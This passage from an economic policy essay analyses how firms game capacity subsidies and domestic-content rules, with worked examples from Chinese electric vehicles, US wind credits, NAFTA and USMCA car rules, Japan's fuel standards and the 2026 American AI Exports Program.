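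A mileage rule makes fraud much more expensive, because the maker has to build a vehicle that runs. But distance is only a proxy for useful transport, and a company can still drive an empty vehicle in circles. An unsold car with the specifications of the popular Roewe eRX5, which uses 15 kWh per 100 km, would take 3,000 kWh to drive 20,000 km. That costs 2,400 yuan at 0.8 yuan per kWh. At 50 km an hour the driving would also take 400 hours, which costs 14,000 yuan if the driver costs 35 yuan an hour. The total is 16,400 yuan, not including wear on the car.

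ICCT's *China announced 2019 subsidies for new energy vehicles* (2019) calculates the subsidy for this model. A private sale earned 49,500 yuan under the 2018 rates and, by the paper's formula, 14,400 yuan under the 2019 rates. In 2019 a fleet sale earned 70% of the private amount.

| Subsidy rates | Fleet sale, at 70% of the private amount | Cost of empty driving | Gain from empty driving |
|---|---|---|---|
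| 2018 | 34,650 yuan | 16,400 yuan | 18,250 yuan |
| 2019 | 10,080 yuan | 16,400 yuan | −6,320 yuan |

Empty driving would have been worthwhile for the car at the 2018 rates but not at the 2019 rates, although the metric was the same. Buses were still open to this kind of gaming. ICCT puts the 2019 subsidy on one 10.5-metre electric bus at 81,000 yuan. Even if that bus used five times as much electricity as the car, driving it empty for 20,000 km would cost only about 26,000 yuan.

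Officials later audited claims for more than 75,000 vehicles sold from 2016 to 2020 and disallowed 21,725 of them, worth 864.9 million yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Chery, BYD may have to repay subsidies after audit finds irregularities*. That is about 40,000 yuan a vehicle, far less than the bus makers had taken in 2015. The auditors did not allege fraud. Carsifu's *Chery denies improper subsidy claims on eco-friendly cars* (2025) reports that they rejected 7,663 of Chery's vehicles, 19 for too little mileage and nearly all the rest for missing certificates. Chery replied that it had told the authorities about the missing papers and that the cars were more than five years old.

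The small number of failures on distance may mean that the rule discouraged makers from selling to idle fleets. It may also mean that Chery sold mostly to private buyers, whom the rule did not cover. The audit cannot separate the two explanations, and after five years its results also depended partly on how well companies had kept their receipts.

The exemption for private cars was based on the assumption that people who register a car intend to drive it. "Zero-mileage used cars", which became a public issue in 2025, undermine that assumption. According to TopAuto, carmakers under pressure to meet sales targets sell new cars in bulk to dealers and traders, who help to register them so that the maker can book a sale. The cars then go on the second-hand market almost unused.

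The national purchase subsidy had ended in 2022, so these sales were not a way to get around the mileage rule. But the government was by then paying trade-in subsidies to car buyers, and Rhodium Group's *China’s Subsidies Are Fueling “Involutionary” Competition in the Auto Sector* (2025) estimates that 47% of sales through May 2025 received them. Some local governments paused their subsidies to investigate whether dealers had used zero-mileage cars to claim rebates. Regardless of what they find, registration is no longer a reliable sign that a car has reached a driver.

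### Wind farms: a grant or a payment per unit

American wind power allows a much cleaner comparison of paying for capacity with paying for use. Since 1992 wind farms had been able to claim a federal tax credit, worth about $23 per megawatt-hour, on the electricity they sold during their first ten years. Developers with little tax to pay needed a financial partner to turn the credits into money, and more than half of those partners left the market in the financial crisis of 2008. In February 2009 Congress therefore let developers take a cash grant of 30% of their investment costs instead. The Treasury paid more than $12 billion in these grants.

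Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney (2022), in *Investment versus Output Subsidies*, measured how the choice between the grant and the tax credit affected wind farms' capacity factor, which is actual output as a percentage of what a farm would produce at full power all the time. Farms that opened from 2009 to 2012 ran at 30.6% with the grant and 36.8% with the tax credit. Little of that gap can be attributed to incentives, because developers with windy sites earn more from a payment per unit of output and so tend to choose the tax credit.

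To get around this, they compared farms that opened just before and just after 1 January 2009, when farms became eligible for the grant. Developers order turbines up to two years ahead, and Congress created the grant too suddenly for anyone to redesign a farm around it. One of the three economists had helped to negotiate the law and recalls that it surprised the industry. Given their turbines and local wind, the 69 farms from 2008 and the 77 from 2009 could have produced almost the same share of their capacity, 37.5% and 37.2%. They actually produced 34.5% and 31.9%.

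Only 51 of the 77 later farms took the grant, so the gap of 2.6 points understates its effect on those that did. Dividing the gap by the share of farms that took the grant gives about 4 points. After adjusting for size, ownership and wind, Aldy and colleagues put the effect at 2.9 points, or roughly 10% of output. A second method, which matched farms from 2009–2012 with similar older ones, gave 12%.

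Maintenance explains part of the output gap. The tax credit raised a typical farm's revenue per unit by about 40%, so each day with a broken gearbox cost the owner more. The rest comes from how grid operators choose power stations, taking the lowest bids first. A wind farm with a credit of $23 per megawatt-hour can pay up to that much to stay on the grid without losing money, while farms with the grant tended to cut back when prices fell below zero. Aldy and colleagues attribute between one-third and two-thirds of the gap to this difference, and think one-third is more realistic.

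The grant's defenders could answer that it was meant to rescue projects, and that a wind farm that produces slightly less power is better than none. Aldy and colleagues estimated the lifetime profits of 211 farms that took the grant and found only six that would have made money with the grant but not with the credit. Another 29 looked unprofitable either way. The grant reduced wind output by 25 million megawatt-hours over the farms' lifetimes if those 29 would have opened anyway, but added 85 million if they opened only because of the grant.

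They prefer the first reading, because developers completed about the same share of planned farms during the grant years as before. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because credit had collapsed and a successful rescue would also have kept the completion rate unchanged. The finding about output per farm is solid, but the conclusion about the rescue depends on 29 farms whose accounts do not add up.

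Leaving the rescue aside, they also estimated that, for all the wind farms that opened from 2009 to 2012, a payment per unit of electricity would have bought the same output as a 30% investment subsidy for 29% less public money.

### Golden Sun

China also paid for capacity. In 2009 it launched the Golden Sun programme to increase the use of solar power at home, partly to rescue panel makers hit by the financial crisis. According to the IEA's *Golden Sun Programme*, the government covered half the cost of grid-connected projects of at least 300 kilowatts, up to 20 megawatts in each province.

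A subsidy based on cost rewards developers for overstating their costs. At a 50% rate, a developer whose project costs 20 yuan per watt should receive 10 yuan per watt, but by declaring a cost of 26 yuan it receives 13 without installing better panels. An industry insider in Dialogue Earth's *Burned by the sun* said that a relatively high proportion of firms overstated their material costs. Meanwhile, competition pushed suppliers' actual prices below the cost of production, and some projects used poor panels, including discarded returns from abroad.

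Golden Sun is harder to judge because its main aim, according to Yuan in *Fraud Plagues Major Solar Subsidy Program in China, Investigation Suggests*, was to keep 10,000 solar businesses open. By that standard, a new panel on a roof is a success even if it generates nothing, because a factory has made a sale, but a returned panel is not. The programme also did not ensure that anyone wanted the electricity. IISD's *Journalist Yuan Ying uncovers unintended impacts of Chinese solar subsidy scheme* quotes a company chairman who did not know who would buy his power or at what price.

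The ministry later paid a fixed sum per watt, so inflating costs no longer raised the subsidy. PV Tech's *China cuts solar subsidies by up to 22% for PV projects* (2012) reports a cut from 9 yuan to 7 yuan per watt for standard silicon panels, and the trade paper Recharge reports a further cut to 5.5 yuan. But a developer still received the same subsidy for a bad panel as for a good one of the same rated power, and saved money by buying the bad one. An AI data centre full of idle accelerators would likewise qualify for a subsidy based on installed capacity.

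In 2013 the government moved to paying for each kilowatt-hour that small solar installations generate. pv magazine's *Solarcon 2013 PV restructuring in China* gave an expected rate of about 0.35 yuan, on top of what the owner saved on electricity bills. It put the official goal at an 8% return, compared with the 19.1% that investors had earned under Golden Sun. One watt of panel generating 1.1 kWh a year would earn 0.385 yuan of subsidy a year, and would take about 14 years to collect the 5.5 yuan that Golden Sun would have paid at the start. A panel that failed in its third year would have collected little more than one yuan per watt.

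### What it costs to pay for use

The same arithmetic shows why firms dislike this kind of subsidy. The average wind farm that took the American grant cost $165 million, so it received about $50 million up front. With 92 megawatts running at 30.6% of capacity, it would instead have earned tax credits of about $5.7 million a year, or $57 million over ten years. Aldy and colleagues assume that investors who bought such credits wanted an 8% return. At that rate, the $57 million was worth only about $38 million when the farm opened, and less if the wind was weaker than expected.

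The government also pays for this delay, because a firm needs a larger subsidy to accept it. The extra subsidy makes sense when the firm can reduce the risk, such as that of a broken gearbox. There is little point in making a firm bear risks it can't control, such as calm weather or a recession that empties a bus company's routes.

Payment can also be slow for reasons unrelated to use. China's 2020 budget included 16 billion yuan for vehicles from 2017 (Abigail, 2019, *RMB31.3 billion budgeted as NEV subsidy in 2020*). In April 2020 the industry ministry was still publishing preliminary results on claims for 2016 and earlier (SMM, 2020, *4.21 Lithium Power Express*). A small maker may not survive the wait, however many kilometres its buses cover. Paying part of the money at registration, as China did from 2018, eases the strain but leaves that part open to the old abuse.

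Payment per unit can also lead to too much output. A wind farm that pays the grid to take its electricity is collecting a subsidy for surplus power. Aldy and colleagues still think that the extra American output did more good than harm, because it often replaced coal power. They put coal's climate damage alone at about $50 per megawatt-hour, twice the credit. This argument weakens as wind's share of the grid grows. They cite a study of Spain, where wind farms supplied a much larger share of electricity than in the United States. The Spanish government replaced payments for output with payments for capacity at existing farms, and the cost of running the system fell because the farms no longer had a reason to keep generating on very windy days.

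## Calculating domestic content and value added

The share of a product that comes from one country cannot be measured directly, so a government that rewards domestic content has to calculate it from the firm's own invoices and accounts. India's electronics ministry avoided this problem by defining value added in phones but not paying firms for it. Governments that tie payments or tariff relief to domestic content usually compare the value of foreign inputs with the product's price or cost, or list the parts and processes that must be local.

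### Three scores for one pump

The pump factory still sells a $100 pump with a $40 imported motor and $35 of parts from local suppliers. Suppose one of the local parts, a $20 controller, contains $8 of imported electronics. The factory keeps the remaining $25 of the price, which consists of $12 for labour and overheads, $5 for marketing and shipping, and $8 profit. A sister company abroad makes the motors, and another sister company buys the finished pumps.

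The transaction-value method starts from the price:

domestic content = (price − foreign inputs) ÷ price.

The pump has $48 of foreign inputs, so it scores 52%.

The net-cost method replaces the price with the cost of making the product. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, net cost meant total cost minus marketing, after-sales service, royalties, shipping and some interest:

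domestic content = (net cost − foreign inputs) ÷ net cost.

The pump's total cost is $92 and its net cost is $87, so it scores 45% by net cost. This score is lower because profit and marketing no longer count as domestic value. NAFTA's rules allowed for this by commonly requiring 60% by transaction value or 50% by net cost, and the pump falls short of both.

The remaining method is to list the parts or processes that must be domestic. For the pump, a ministry might list four steps: casting the housing, assembling the controller, winding the motor coils and assembling the motor. The factory and its suppliers do two of them. Trade agreements often use a related test, under which the finished product must fall in a different customs category from its imported parts.

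### Raising the score without moving production

The factory could meet the requirement by buying a local motor. It could also meet it through any of the changes below, none of which would affect who makes which parts or where.

| Change | Transaction value | Net cost | Listed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 45% | 2 of 4 |
| The sister company cuts the motor's price from $40 to $34 | 58% | 48% | 2 of 4 |
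| The factory raises the pump's price to its sister distributor from $100 to $115 | 58% | 45% | 2 of 4 |
| The controller counts as wholly domestic | 60% | 54% | 2 of 4 |
| The factory adds a $10 maintenance contract to the price | 56% | 45% | 2 of 4 |
| All four together | 73% | 58% | 2 of 4 |

The motor's price and the pump's price are both transfer prices, which one part of a company charges another. Cutting the motor's price by $6 moves $6 of profit from the sister company to the factory, and the group's total pre-tax profit stays the same. Raising the pump's price likewise moves profit from the distributor to the factory. To guard against this, NAFTA required a producer that sold more than 85% of a product to related companies to use net cost, which ignores the selling price.

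The change to the controller is called roll-up, and it is usually legal. Many rules let a manufacturer treat a part as wholly domestic once the part passes its own test. The controller is 60% domestic, so under a 60% rule for parts, its $8 of foreign electronics counts as domestic in the pump's calculation. This is the most effective single change in the table, and the only one that gets the pump past both pass marks.

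Net cost excludes the maintenance contract because it is after-sales service. But if the factory's accountants relabeled the $10 as engineering work on the production line, net cost would rise to $97 and the score to 50.5%, just over the pass mark. Detecting this would require a close reading of the accounts.

### When content rules meet corporate tax

Transfer prices also determine where a company pays tax, so tax incentives can reinforce or weaken a content rule. Mukunoki and Okoshi (2020), in *Tariff Elimination versus Tax Avoidance*, modelled a multinational that assembles a product in one member of a free trade area and sells it in another. The company can buy an input inside the area or make it more cheaply in a low-tax country outside. A rule of origin decides whether a product counts as made in the member countries. Without one, the company in the model always makes the input outside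 and charges itself a high price for it, so that the profit appears where tax is low. A content rule limits that price, because an expensive foreign input lowers the regional share.

A simplified version with numbers, which holds the price and the number of sales fixed, shows what the company does instead. The product sells for $100. The outside input costs $30 to make and the regional one costs $35 to buy. Tax is 30% in the assembling country and 10% outside. If the company charges itself r dollars for the outside input and the product qualifies for tariff-free sale, its profit after tax is

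0.7 × (100 − r) + 0.9 × (r − 30) = 43 + 0.2r.

With the regional input, profit after tax is $45.50.

| Required regional share | Highest r allowed | Profit with outside input | Profit with regional input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $40 | $51 | $45.50 |
| 70% | $30 | $49 | $45.50 |
| 80% | $20 | $47 | $45.50 |
| 90% | $10 | $45 | $45.50 |

Each dollar the company cuts from the input's price costs it only 20 cents in extra tax. It therefore keeps cutting, even below the cost of production, for required shares up to 87.5%. Above that, it buys the regional input. (If the tariff were low enough, it would pay the tariff instead.) At 80%, the company reports a loss of $10 per unit in the low-tax country, which its other profits there can absorb. Mukunoki and Okoshi emphasise the odd result that a content rule can push profit from a low-tax country to a high-tax one. They count this as a benefit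 because the high-tax country collects more revenue, but it is a failure for a ministry that wanted local inputs.

Tax authorities generally require companies to charge their affiliates what they would charge an unrelated buyer, so a company that charges an affiliate $20 for a $30 input risks an audit. But the low-tax country supplying the input is the one with a reason to object, because it loses tax revenue. The assembling country's tax office gains from the low price, and its customs office loses only if there is a tariff on the input. According to Mukunoki and Okoshi, customs and tax officials have rarely worked together, and the World Customs Organization has been urging them to exchange data. A subsidy office could apply the same idea by accepting only input prices that the firm has also declared to both customs and tax officials.

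How often firms adjust transfer prices to pass content tests is unknown. Mukunoki and Okoshi is a theoretical paper. It cites several empirical studies in which multinationals adjusted transfer prices to save tax, and a 1998 warning by the economist Lorraine Eden that firms could raise their North American content by underpricing foreign parts and overpricing local ones. It also cites a count in which 68 of 87 trade agreements used a value test for at least some products. The opportunity is therefore common and price adjustment is well documented, but a ministry cannot infer from this evidence how many of the products that pass its test would have failed on honest invoices.

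### North American cars

Car rules in NAFTA and its 2020 successor, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), have used the net-cost method for decades. NAFTA eventually required 62.5% of a car's net cost to be North American. To prevent roll-up, negotiators listed parts whose foreign value carmakers had to trace through the supply chain. If a listed part came from Japan and a plant in Ohio built it into an engine, its value still counted as foreign in the finished car.

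Foreign parts that were not on the list counted as regional. Negotiators drew up the list in the early 1990s, and it changed little as carmakers added more electronics to their cars. Suppose a car had a net cost of $20,000, including $7,000 of listed foreign parts and $2,500 of unlisted foreign electronics. It would score 65% and qualify without the carmaker adjusting any invoices, even though its real regional share was 52.5%.

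The rules still affected what firms bought. Mukunoki and Okoshi cite a 2018 study by Conconi and colleagues, which concluded that NAFTA's rules of origin reduced imports of inputs from countries outside the agreement. So a content rule that firms can partly evade can still move production, though the finding also suggests that firms bought inputs less efficiently.

USMCA dropped the tracing list, counted all foreign parts, and raised the requirement in stages to 75% of net cost. It also named seven core parts that must qualify on their own: the engine, transmission, body and chassis, axles, suspension, steering and, in electric cars, the battery. Because of this second rule, a carmaker could no longer make up for a foreign engine with regional seats and carpets.

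Roll-up later returned for core parts. USMCA gives carmakers easier ways to qualify these parts, such as averaging all seven as if they were one. The United States argued that a core part that qualified this way could not then count as wholly regional in the car's total. Mexico and Canada disagreed, and a dispute panel ruled for them in a report released in January 2023.

The loophole grows with the core parts' share of the car's cost. If they make up half of a $20,000 net cost and are exactly 75% regional, they contain $2,500 of foreign value. With roll-up, the carmaker ignores that $2,500, buys another $5,000 of foreign parts for the rest of the car, and reports 75%. The actual regional share is 62.5%, the same as NAFTA's old requirement, and it is lower still if the suppliers of the core parts also used roll-up. Without roll-up, the carmaker could buy only $2,500 of other foreign parts.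 The drafters could have settled this in 2018 with one sentence stating whether a part that passes its own test counts in full.

### Credit for software and investment in Indonesia

Indonesia let firms earn domestic content credit for things that are not in the product. From 2017, it required 4G phones sold there to have a domestic content score of at least 30%, which it later raised to 35%. The industry ministry let companies choose how to earn the score. On the hardware route, manufacturing made up 70% of the score, and development and applications made up the rest. On the software route, applications made up 70% and manufacturing 10%. A company could also promise to invest in innovation, and an investment of more than 1 trillion rupiah (about $75 million at the time) earned a score of 40%.

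A phone assembled abroad from foreign parts could therefore have a higher domestic content score than one assembled in Indonesia. Apple chose the investment route and paid for academies that trained software developers. In October 2024 the ministry blocked sales of the iPhone 16 because Apple had spent 1.48 trillion rupiah of the 1.71 trillion it had promised. Apple then offered a factory for AirTags, its tracking devices. The industry minister at first refused to count it because an AirTag is not part of a phone. The two sides reached a broader investment agreement in early 2025.

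The ministry had openly set a price for the exemption and enforced it, so Apple did not game this rule in any hidden way. Trained developers may also be worth more to Indonesia than a line that only assembles imported parts. But a "40% domestic" score earned this way does not show how much of the phone was made in Indonesia, and officials who average such scores with ones based on local production cannot tell whether the country's factories are making more. A ministry that wants both training and components would do better to count them separately.

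### Which method held up

The list of steps resisted price manipulation best, since none of the changes in the pump table affected its result. But engineers have to decide which steps matter, inspectors have to visit factories, and somebody has to revise the list as the product changes, which NAFTA's members failed to do for cars. A careless definition also lets the bolted motor halves qualify.

The net-cost method resisted inflated selling prices and padded services, but not low transfer prices for inputs or roll-up. It is probably the most expensive method to administer, because officials have to examine a company's cost accounts, check how it divides overheads between products, and collect declarations from its suppliers. The transaction-value method needs little more than a sales invoice and a list of foreign inputs, but it resisted none of the changes in the table. Indonesia's investment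 route was also easy to check, because it measured spending.

The core-parts design in USMCA is the most promising of these, provided that foreign value inside a part is still counted as foreign. It lists only a few parts that rarely change, which makes the list easier to maintain, and uses the accounts for everything else.

### The American AI Exports Program

In April 2026 the United States applied a content test to AI hardware through the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American AI technology to foreign buyers. The programme aims to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. A consortium of companies offers products or services in five layers: hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. If the Department of Commerce designates the package, American officials promote it abroad,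 may give its export licences priority review, and refer it to federal lenders. The programme does not itself pay cash, so it is weaker support than a grant, but access to public finance can be valuable.

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the Commerce Department presumes that a package meets the content part of its national-interest test if the consortium shows, "through reasonable efforts", that US content makes up at least 51% of the value of the hardware layer. US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including the cost of American inputs, assembly and associated services.

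To work out which company supplies most of each layer, the call values goods at ex-factory prices, which exclude shipping and distributors' margins, and services at contract value. It refers to the same Commerce web page for its definition of US content. Ex-factory prices do not help when an American assembler buys circuit boards from its own plant abroad, because the price is then a transfer price between parts of the same company.

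The hardware layer also includes cloud services, though the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page lists only data centres, cooling systems, chips, servers, storage and networking. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had recommended in *America’s AI Exports Program* that the government accept cloud services run by American companies as a form of export. A consortium can include cloud services in the layer, but it is much less clear that they count as American content, because running a data centre is not obviously a service associated with manufacturing.

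### From 40% to 51%

A hypothetical consortium offers a hardware layer worth $100 million. Of this, $60 million is for accelerators designed by an American company and made in Asia. The other $40 million is for American-made networking equipment and racks and for assembly in Texas, so US content is 40%.

The foreign customer also needs cooling and power equipment, and had planned to buy $15 million of it directly from an American factory. It had also planned to pay the Texas plant $8 million, under a separate contract, to join the servers into a working cluster and test it before shipping. The consortium moves both purchases into its package.

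| Hardware layer | Total value | US content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original package | $100 million | $40 million | 40% |
| With the cooling and power equipment | $115 million | $55 million | 48% |
| With the factory integration and testing too | $123 million | $63 million | 51.2% |

The package now qualifies for the presumption. The equipment is a good made in the United States, and the integration and testing are services associated with manufacturing, so both fit the official definition. But no American factory has gained an order, and the accelerators still come from Asia.

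The result is less certain for cloud services. If the consortium adds $30 million of computing time from an American cloud company to the original package, the total rises to $130 million. The domestic share falls to 31% if Commerce decides that running a cloud is not associated with manufacturing, but rises to 54% if it counts the whole contract. A cautious consortium would leave the cloud out of the calculation or ask Commerce first.

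Chip design is an even larger ambiguity. Suppose the accelerators' designer pays $15 million of the $60 million to factories abroad, spends $12 million on research and administration in the United States, and keeps $33 million as profit. A consortium might argue that design is a service associated with manufacturing. If Commerce agreed to count the $12 million, the original package would reach 52% without any change to its contents.

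Other American agencies would score the same chips differently. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal lender to which Commerce might refer a consortium, requires more than 50% American content by cost, according to its *U.S. Product Content What It Means to Exporters*. Its test counts research and administration but excludes profit, so the accelerators would score 44% ($12 million out of $27 million). They would score 75% under the ordinary transaction-value formula, because it counts the designer's profit as domestic, and zero under a strict reading of Commerce's definition.

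The bank also tests each product separately, so adding American cooling units would not help a foreign chip qualify. Commerce measures the aggregate value of the whole layer, which is why bundling works. Commerce could fix this by setting a separate minimum for accelerators and servers, as USMCA does for engines and transmissions, though few packages might pass while so much chip production is in Asia.

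### A presumption without much force

Commerce neither automatically designates packages that meet the 51% threshold nor automatically disqualifies those that miss it. The consortium supplies its own valuation and percentage. If officials learn that a package falls short, the International Trade Administration says only that Commerce "may contact the proposer to request adjustments". The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* give doubts about ownership, export-control investigations and weak cybersecurity as examples of reasons for rejection. They do not list a shortfall in hardware content, although it could fall under the general heading of programme requirements.

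The payment a firm could lose and the added penalty are both close to zero here, so little deters firms from inflating the percentage. Because the payment is so small, they also gain little from doing so, apart from an easier review. The rule may do little harm, but it gives companies almost no reason to move production to the United States.

The same call contains much stricter rules about ownership. No member, subcontractor or local partner in a consortium may be based in or controlled by a "country of concern", and AI models must generally be at least 51% American-owned. Putting ownership ahead of manufacturing is defensible given the programme's stated purpose. A government that wants foreign customers to depend on American rather than Chinese technology cares who controls the chips and models, and a hard 51% rule for manufacturing might exclude the accelerators that customers most want.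 Commerce can even let a foreign company supply most of the hardware when the package is for that company's home country. But if manufacturing is a secondary aim, a precise-looking percentage makes it look more important than it is.

Federal agencies handle a shortfall more firmly. EXIM's *Sub-51% U.S. Content Criteria* allows the bank to support a transaction below 51% if at least one of seven stated factors applies, such as keeping a particular factory line open. The exporter therefore has to name the benefit that replaces the missing content. The Advocacy Center, through which the International Trade Administration supports American bidders for foreign contracts, presumes a national interest at 50%, but counts all the American goods and services in the bid. A consortium that applied to all three offices could truthfully report a different figure to each.

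### The first designations

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). In mid-November Commerce designated 33 consortia under the scheme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). Several companies lead more than one consortium, so IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM. The article gives no hardware percentages, so it does not show how many of the 33 consortia relied on the 51% presumption.

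*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package from the software company Salesforce that runs on Hyperforce, its cloud architecture on American infrastructure. The buyer of such a package may never own a server, so the content calculation depends on whether officials assess the cloud contract itself or where the underlying machines were made.

Meeting the content test would not show that the programme had changed anything. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the government not to use the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Even if the Salesforce package were entirely American, it might have reached the same customers without government support.

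The next round may involve no hardware. From 30 November companies could apply for support for a single foreign deal, and they need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. If a company sells software to a customer that already has servers, a hardware content test would have nothing to measure.

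## Setting thresholds and closing other routes to the money

Once officials can calculate a domestic content score, they have to decide which scores earn money. They usually set a single pass mark, such as the 75% that North American cars need for tariff-free trade. This gives firms just below the mark a very different incentive from other firms.

### What the last percentage point is worth

Suppose the government pays $20 for every $100 pump with at least 60% domestic content, and nothing for a pump below that. Each extra percentage point of domestic content costs a factory $1.50 more than importing the same parts.

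| Starting content | Cost of reaching 60% | Gain after the $20 payment | What the factory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | $21 | −$1 | Stays at 46% |
| 52% | $12 | $8 | Moves to 60% |
| 58% | $3 | $17 | Moves to 60% |
| 62% | $0 | $20 | Stays at 62% |

The factory at 52% earns nothing for the first seven points it adds, $20 for the eighth and nothing for a ninth, so it stops at exactly 60%. It also has a strong reason to find a cheaper way to gain those eight points. If it cuts the transfer price of its imported motor from $40 to $32, its score reaches 60% with no new local parts, and it keeps nearly the whole $20.

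Both responses cause what economists call bunching, an excess of firms just above the line. Researchers measure it by sorting firms into narrow bands by score, fitting a smooth curve to the bands away from the line, and using the curve to estimate how many firms would otherwise be just above the line. If the curve predicts ten factories between 60% and 61% but there are forty, about thirty moved there because of the rule.

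Bunching at a threshold does not by itself show how firms reached it. A factory that bought local parts and one that rewrote an invoice end up in the same band, so an auditor also needs to know whether the number of imported motors fell. Bunching is much clearer evidence of gaming when the government never wanted firms to change the measured quantity.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy standards are such a case. They were meant to reduce fuel use, but the government set easier targets for heavier cars, in steps. Under the standard that applied until 2008, a car just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 km per litre, and at 1,520 kg the target dropped to 10.5. Each carmaker had to meet the average target for the cars it sold, so adding a few kilograms to move one popular model up a step lowered the target for its whole fleet.

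Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, sorted every car model on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013 into 10 kg bands. They found 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kg as would be expected from a smooth curve, and more than eight times as many at 2,020 kg. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the spikes moved to the new steps, so the old spikes cannot have reflected a natural weight for a family car.

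Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier, by 110 kg on average, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. The estimate is cautious because they assumed that no car moved up more than one weight step. Extra weight raises fuel use, which the standard was meant to reduce, and makes a car more dangerous to people outside it. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the additional deaths at about $1 billion a year, but this figure is rougher than the weight estimates because it treats 10% of models as 10% of sales.

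The government considered weight because a flat target would have cost the makers of large cars far more than the makers of small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard did better than a flat one when firms could not trade, even after counting the distortion. A flat standard did better still when firms that beat their targets could sell the surplus to firms that missed theirs.

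From 2009 the government also paid buyers about $1,000 for any model that met the new target for its weight. A carmaker could make a model qualify by improving the engine or by adding enough weight to reach an easier target.

### Why a stricter rule can lower compliance

If firms bunch at a 60% threshold, whether raising it to 75% increases local content depends on what firms lose by missing it.

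Under a trade agreement, a carmaker that misses the required regional share can still sell its car across the border if it pays the tariff. *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2024) models this choice. The firm can buy each part inside the region or, often more cheaply, outside it. If buying enough regional parts to meet the requirement would add more cost than the tariff, the firm pays the tariff, and then has no reason to buy any regional part that costs more than an import. The name comes from the Laffer curve for taxes, on which revenue first rises with the tax rate and then falls.

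Three hypothetical carmakers each sell a $20,000 car across the border and, without a rule, would buy 60% of its content in the region. Each additional percentage point of regional content costs Maker A $25 per car, Maker B $40 and Maker C $80. Complying with the rule saves $500 per car at a tariff of 2.5%, the American rate on cars when the rules changed in 2020.

| Required share | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C | Who complies | Average regional share |
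|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | $62.50 | $100 | $200 | All three | 62.5% |
| 69% | $225 | $360 | $720 | A and B | 66% |
| 75% | $375 | $600 | $1,200 | A | 65% |
| 85% | $625 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Nobody | 60% |

The average is highest under one of the middle rules, and the 85% rule has no effect. With a 25% tariff, the American rate on trucks, complying would save $5,000, so all three makers would meet even the 85% requirement.

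Real thresholds come from bargaining rather than calculations like this. Head, Mayer and Melitz (2023) recount in *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements* that NAFTA's negotiators arrived at 62.5% by splitting the difference between Canada's 60% and the 65% that Mexico had accepted. When NAFTA was being replaced, American negotiators reportedly asked for 85% and settled for 75%.

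They also report how often importers claimed the tariff-free rate as the new requirement rose in stages. Importers claimed it on 99.4% of Mexican cars entering the United States in 2019, when the requirement was 62.5%, and on 86.8% in 2021, when it was 69%. For Mexican cars entering Canada, the share fell from 99.2% to 81.5%. For Mexican trucks entering the United States, which faced a 25% tariff if they didn't meet the requirement, it fell only from 100% to 99.8%.

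The new agreement also introduced other tests, including minimum shares of North American steel and of work by people earning at least $16 an hour, so the fall does not measure the effect of the content share alone. The contrast between cars and trucks still fits the model well, as does a Federal Reserve (2025) estimate that complying with the car rules costs as much as a tariff of 1.4% to 2.5%. At the upper end, a carmaker facing the 2.5% tariff gained nothing by complying.

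The effect on jobs is less certain. In the 2024 paper, if carmakers cannot move their assembly plants, the 75% rule lowers employment in car production in all three countries but raises employment in truck production in Canada and Mexico. If they can move plants, the United States gains jobs but Canada and Mexico lose more, and North American employment falls by 0.5%. An earlier draft (Melitz 2022) had predicted a 1.2% rise. Because the prediction changed from a rise to a fall, the model is better evidence that a peak exists than of where it is.

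Drafters need to know which parts firms would buy locally anyway. In 2018 the median engine worldwide travelled 172 km to the car plant, and the median transmission 682 km. Head and colleagues infer that carmakers would buy most engines nearby under almost any rule, so a stricter rule mainly changes where they buy transmissions and similar parts. A threshold that firms already meet with engines and other bulky parts won't change what they buy, and one they would still miss by a wide margin after buying transmissions locally may lead them to give up the subsidy.

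A subsidy payment takes the place of the tariff saved, so raising the required share without changing the payment has the same limit.

### The leased-car route

A firm that finds a condition too expensive to meet may also look for the same money under an easier one. The Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of August 2022, offered buyers of electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500 if final assembly took place in North America. From January 2023 the law also limited the buyer's income and the car's price. From April it split the credit into two halves of $3,750, one depending on the source of the battery's minerals and the other on the source of its components.

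A separate credit for commercial vehicles, also worth up to $7,500, had none of these conditions. In December 2022 the Treasury announced that leasing companies could claim it for cars they leased to private drivers. A family that bought an electric car built in Germany received no credit, but if the family leased the car, the leasing company could claim up to $7,500 and pass the money on through lower lease payments.

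Allcott, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of “Buy American”*, compared petrol cars with models that had lost the purchase credit because they were assembled abroad. During 2023, the share of drivers who leased rose by 40 to 45 percentage points for the excluded models, relative to petrol cars. Using a model of the whole market, the researchers attribute about 85% of the shift towards leasing to the trade restrictions and the rest to the income limits.

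They estimate that the leasing route returned 45 to 68 cents of benefit for each public dollar, although some combinations of assumptions about climate damage and the alternative policy raise the American figure as high as $1.11. The credits as a whole returned $1.96 per dollar compared with the policy they replaced. Leasing returned less because many people who leased a subsidised foreign electric car would otherwise have bought an American one, or the same foreign one without a subsidy. The money mostly went to foreign carmakers and put few additional electric cars on the road.

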